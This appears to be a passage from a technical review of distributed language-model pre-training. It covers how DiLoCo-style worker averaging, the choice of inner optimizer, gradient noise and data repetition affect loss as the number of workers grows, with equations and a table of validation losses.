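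Douillard and colleagues also compared the averaged model with one worker's model. The loss was 2.77 for the worker's model, 2.68 for the averaged model, and 2.67 for the model from the outer optimizer. Averaging therefore improves substantially on the individual workers' models but does not beat pooled training.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training with eight workers matched data-parallel training on downstream tasks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, on up to 141 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but benchmark scores can miss small differences or show ones that aren't real. In Douillard and colleagues' C4 runs, two methods with the same loss of 2.49 differed by almost 3 percentage points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

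### Noise that builds up between averagings

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) explains why using more workers gives worse results even when they draw from the same distribution and the generalization gap is negligible. The explanation is for linear regression with many parameters, where both the inner and the outer optimizer are SGD. In this model, gradient noise increases with the loss. Noise from one step raises a worker's loss, which makes its next steps noisier.

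At a fixed global batch $B$, the noise after a round of $H$ local steps is a sum of terms with coefficients

$$\frac{\nu^2\,\eta^{2s}\,K^{s-1}}{B^s}, \qquad s = 1, \dots, H,$$

where $s$ counts how many times noise has fed into further noise. Each worker's batch is $K$ times smaller, so every noisy step contributes a factor $K$, and the final averaging removes only one of them. The first term does not depend on $K$. The second is 16 times larger with 16 workers than with one. With $H = 1$ only the first term exists, which agrees with the equivalence between one-step averaging and ordinary SGD. If each worker's batch stays fixed instead, adding workers divides all of the noise by $K$.

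Agarwala suggests dividing the inner step size by $\sqrt K$ and multiplying the outer one by $\sqrt K$. This makes the coefficients equal to those of a single worker, except when there are many workers or the steps are large. The rule only partly fits the language-model runs. Charles and colleagues found that more workers need a larger outer step, as the rule suggests. But their fitted inner step size rises about 1.8-fold between one worker and eight, whereas under the rule it would fall 2.8-fold. Their best batch size also doubled over that range, which explains some of the difference, and AdamW responds to noise differently from SGD.

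Agarwala also proves that, under mild conditions, a single worker with an outer step size above 1 and a smaller inner step size can converge faster than SGD with its best step size. The gain from one-worker DiLoCo may therefore come from better optimization, so flat minima may not be needed to explain it.

Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, reach a similar picture for smooth convex losses and workers with identically distributed data. Up to a constant, their bound on the excess loss, for the average of all the models along the way, is

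$$\frac{D^2}{\eta\nu RH} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2\max(\nu, 1)}{K} + \alpha\,\eta^2\sigma^2 H,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting model to the optimum, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one worker's gradient, and $\alpha$ is the smoothness constant. The first term is the progress still to be made. The second is noise that averaging reduces. The third comes from the workers drifting apart during a round, and more workers do not reduce it.

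If each worker's batch is fixed and $\nu \le 1$, the drift term exceeds the averaged noise once $K$ is above $1/(\alpha\eta H)$. For $\alpha\eta = 0.001$ and $H = 30$ local steps, this threshold is about 33 workers. If the global batch is fixed instead, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $K$, so the averaged noise stays constant for a given $\nu$ and the drift term grows with every added worker.

Setting the outer step size $\nu$ above 1 speeds up progress and can make up for an inner step that is too small, but it also amplifies the noise. Momentum has much the same effect, since the effective outer step size is $\nu/(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the momentum coefficient. This may be why practitioners rarely set $\nu$ above 1. When noise dominates, a smaller outer step is better. In Khaled and colleagues' simulations on a quadratic loss, the best value fell from 1.0 to 0.1 as the noise increased.

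Khaled and colleagues also trained language models with 150 million parameters, keeping each worker's batch fixed so that every new worker added computation. The gains from adding workers soon levelled off, while data-parallel training kept improving with larger batches or more steps. The average cosine similarity between workers' updates fell from 30% with two workers to 10% with 16, which the researchers offer as one possible reason for the plateau.

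### The inner optimizer matters more than the drift

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) found a large drop in performance even when the workers averaged after every step, so drift between averagings cannot be the whole explanation.

SGD does not have this drawback, but AdamW does, because it divides each parameter's update by a measure of its gradient's size. Suppose a parameter has a true gradient of 1, and the noise in its whole-batch gradient has variance 1. Ignoring momentum, data-parallel AdamW divides by about $\sqrt{1+1}$ and takes an average step of 0.71. If 64 workers split the batch, the noise in each worker's gradient has variance 64, so each worker divides by about $\sqrt{65}$ and takes an average step of 0.12. A parameter with no gradient noise takes a step of 1 in both cases. Splitting the batch therefore changes the relative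 sizes of the parameters' steps, and no single step size can restore them.

Belilovsky and colleagues compared several inner optimizers at a fixed global batch, with up to 96 workers. Muon replaces the singular values of each update matrix by a common value. SOAP and SPlus first rotate the update into coordinates in which its entries are less correlated. SOAP then applies Adam there, while SPlus keeps only the sign of each entry. For models with 512 million parameters, trained on 10.25 billion tokens with 30 steps between averagings, the validation losses were:

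| Inner optimizer | Data-parallel | 8 workers | 32 workers | 96 workers | Increase at 96 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 0.312 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 0.201 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 0.113 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 0.053 |

The choice of optimizer changes the cost of 96 workers sixfold. SOAP with 32 workers even beats data-parallel AdamW.

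The runs that averaged after every step used a smaller model, with 178 million parameters, and plain averaging as the outer step. With 64 AdamW workers, the loss was 0.277 above data-parallel training, compared with 0.328 in the runs with 30 local steps and outer momentum. Most of the gap was therefore present even when the workers had no time to drift apart. The comparison does not isolate the effect of drift exactly, because the outer optimizer also differed. Muon did much worse with averaging at every step than with 30 local steps, with losses of 3.417 and 3.099, and drift cannot explain that difference.

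To find the cause, Belilovsky and colleagues split the squared error of the averaged update, relative to the expected data-parallel update, into a systematic difference in the mean, as in the example with 64 workers, and random noise. After 30 local steps, in the directions with the most noise, the systematic part was on average 7.5% to 19% as large as the random part.

The direction of the noise also matters. With 64 AdamW workers, the noisiest direction had 460 to 730 times the curvature of a random direction, so errors along it raise the loss much more. With SPlus, the ratio was 1.5. Averaging still helps most in sharp directions, but here it only removes noise added by the workers' smaller batches.

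Lengthening AdamW's running mean of squared gradients removes part of its loss penalty. The mean normally covers a fixed number of steps, so with smaller batches it covers fewer tokens. Lengthening it in proportion to the number of workers lowered the loss from 2.884 to 2.849 for 64 workers at 512 million parameters. Belilovsky and colleagues say their main comparison already uses this rule, yet its AdamW loss for the same size and number of workers is 2.881. The AdamW row of the table may therefore overstate the penalty somewhat.

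### Should the model be smaller?

*Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning* approaches the number of workers from the side of generalization bounds. It derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap for SGD near a minimum and asks which number of parameters makes the bound smallest. If total computation is fixed and training is long, the best size with $K$ workers is

$$d^*_K = \frac{\rho}{K^{\gamma-1}}\; d^*_{\text{pool}},$$

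where $\rho$ depends on the batch sizes and on how much the workers' data differ. Since the theorem takes $\gamma$ to be above 1, the best model shrinks as workers join.

The exponent comes almost directly from the assumption that averaging over $K$ workers divides the covariance of the gradient noise by $K^\gamma$. If the noise were independent and of equal size across workers, $\gamma$ would be 1 and the best model size would not depend on $K$. The paper attributes the larger exponent to heterogeneity. It chooses the model size by minimizing a bound on the generalization gap, which leaves out the training loss.

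The experiments show the predicted trend. They used ten vision transformers, image models with 11.6 to 75.4 million parameters, trained on 60,000 images split very unevenly by class. The best model size, meaning the one whose features gave the highest accuracy when a simple classifier was trained on them, fell as a power of the number of workers. The exponents were between $-0.28$ and $-0.48$, so ten times as many workers cut the best size to between a third and a half of what it was. Residual networks behaved similarly.

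For language models trained on evenly divided text, the evidence is, if anything, against the idea that more workers call for a smaller model. Charles and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 1, 4 and 16 times the usual number of tokens, with up to four workers. The curves of loss against computation had nearly the same shape for every number of workers. The image experiments used both heterogeneous shards and a small dataset, and either could explain the difference.

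### When the gap could return

The single-pass argument fails once workers train on the same text more than once, which is becoming more common as new text runs short. With $P$ passes, the convex bound above becomes $2G^2\eta P/B$, which grows with $P$ but still does not depend on the number of workers.

Repeating training data can harm even a single model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a tenth of the training tokens came from repeated documents, and the damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model only matched one trained without repetition on about two thirds of the computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) varied repetition more widely, with up to 15 repeats of the whole dataset for models of 15 million to a billion parameters. It also tested two strengths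 of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Both studies trained single models, so neither shows whether averaging makes overfitting better or worse. The closest measurement with several workers is the TinyStories experiment, in which workers that reread their data had a wider generalization gap but a lower test loss when they averaged more often.

Fine-tuning on small shards could bring the generalization gap back faster. If 10,000 examples are split among eight workers, and each worker takes 30 steps with batches of 32 between averagings, it gets through about three quarters of its shard per round. With 64 workers, each has 156 examples and goes through them about six times before the next averaging, so it has time to overfit them on its own. The convex bound does not capture this effect of the number of workers on how the data are used. There is also little evidence for language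 models. Gholami and Seferoglu fine-tuned OPT-125M on several workers, but they reported the test loss and not the gap.
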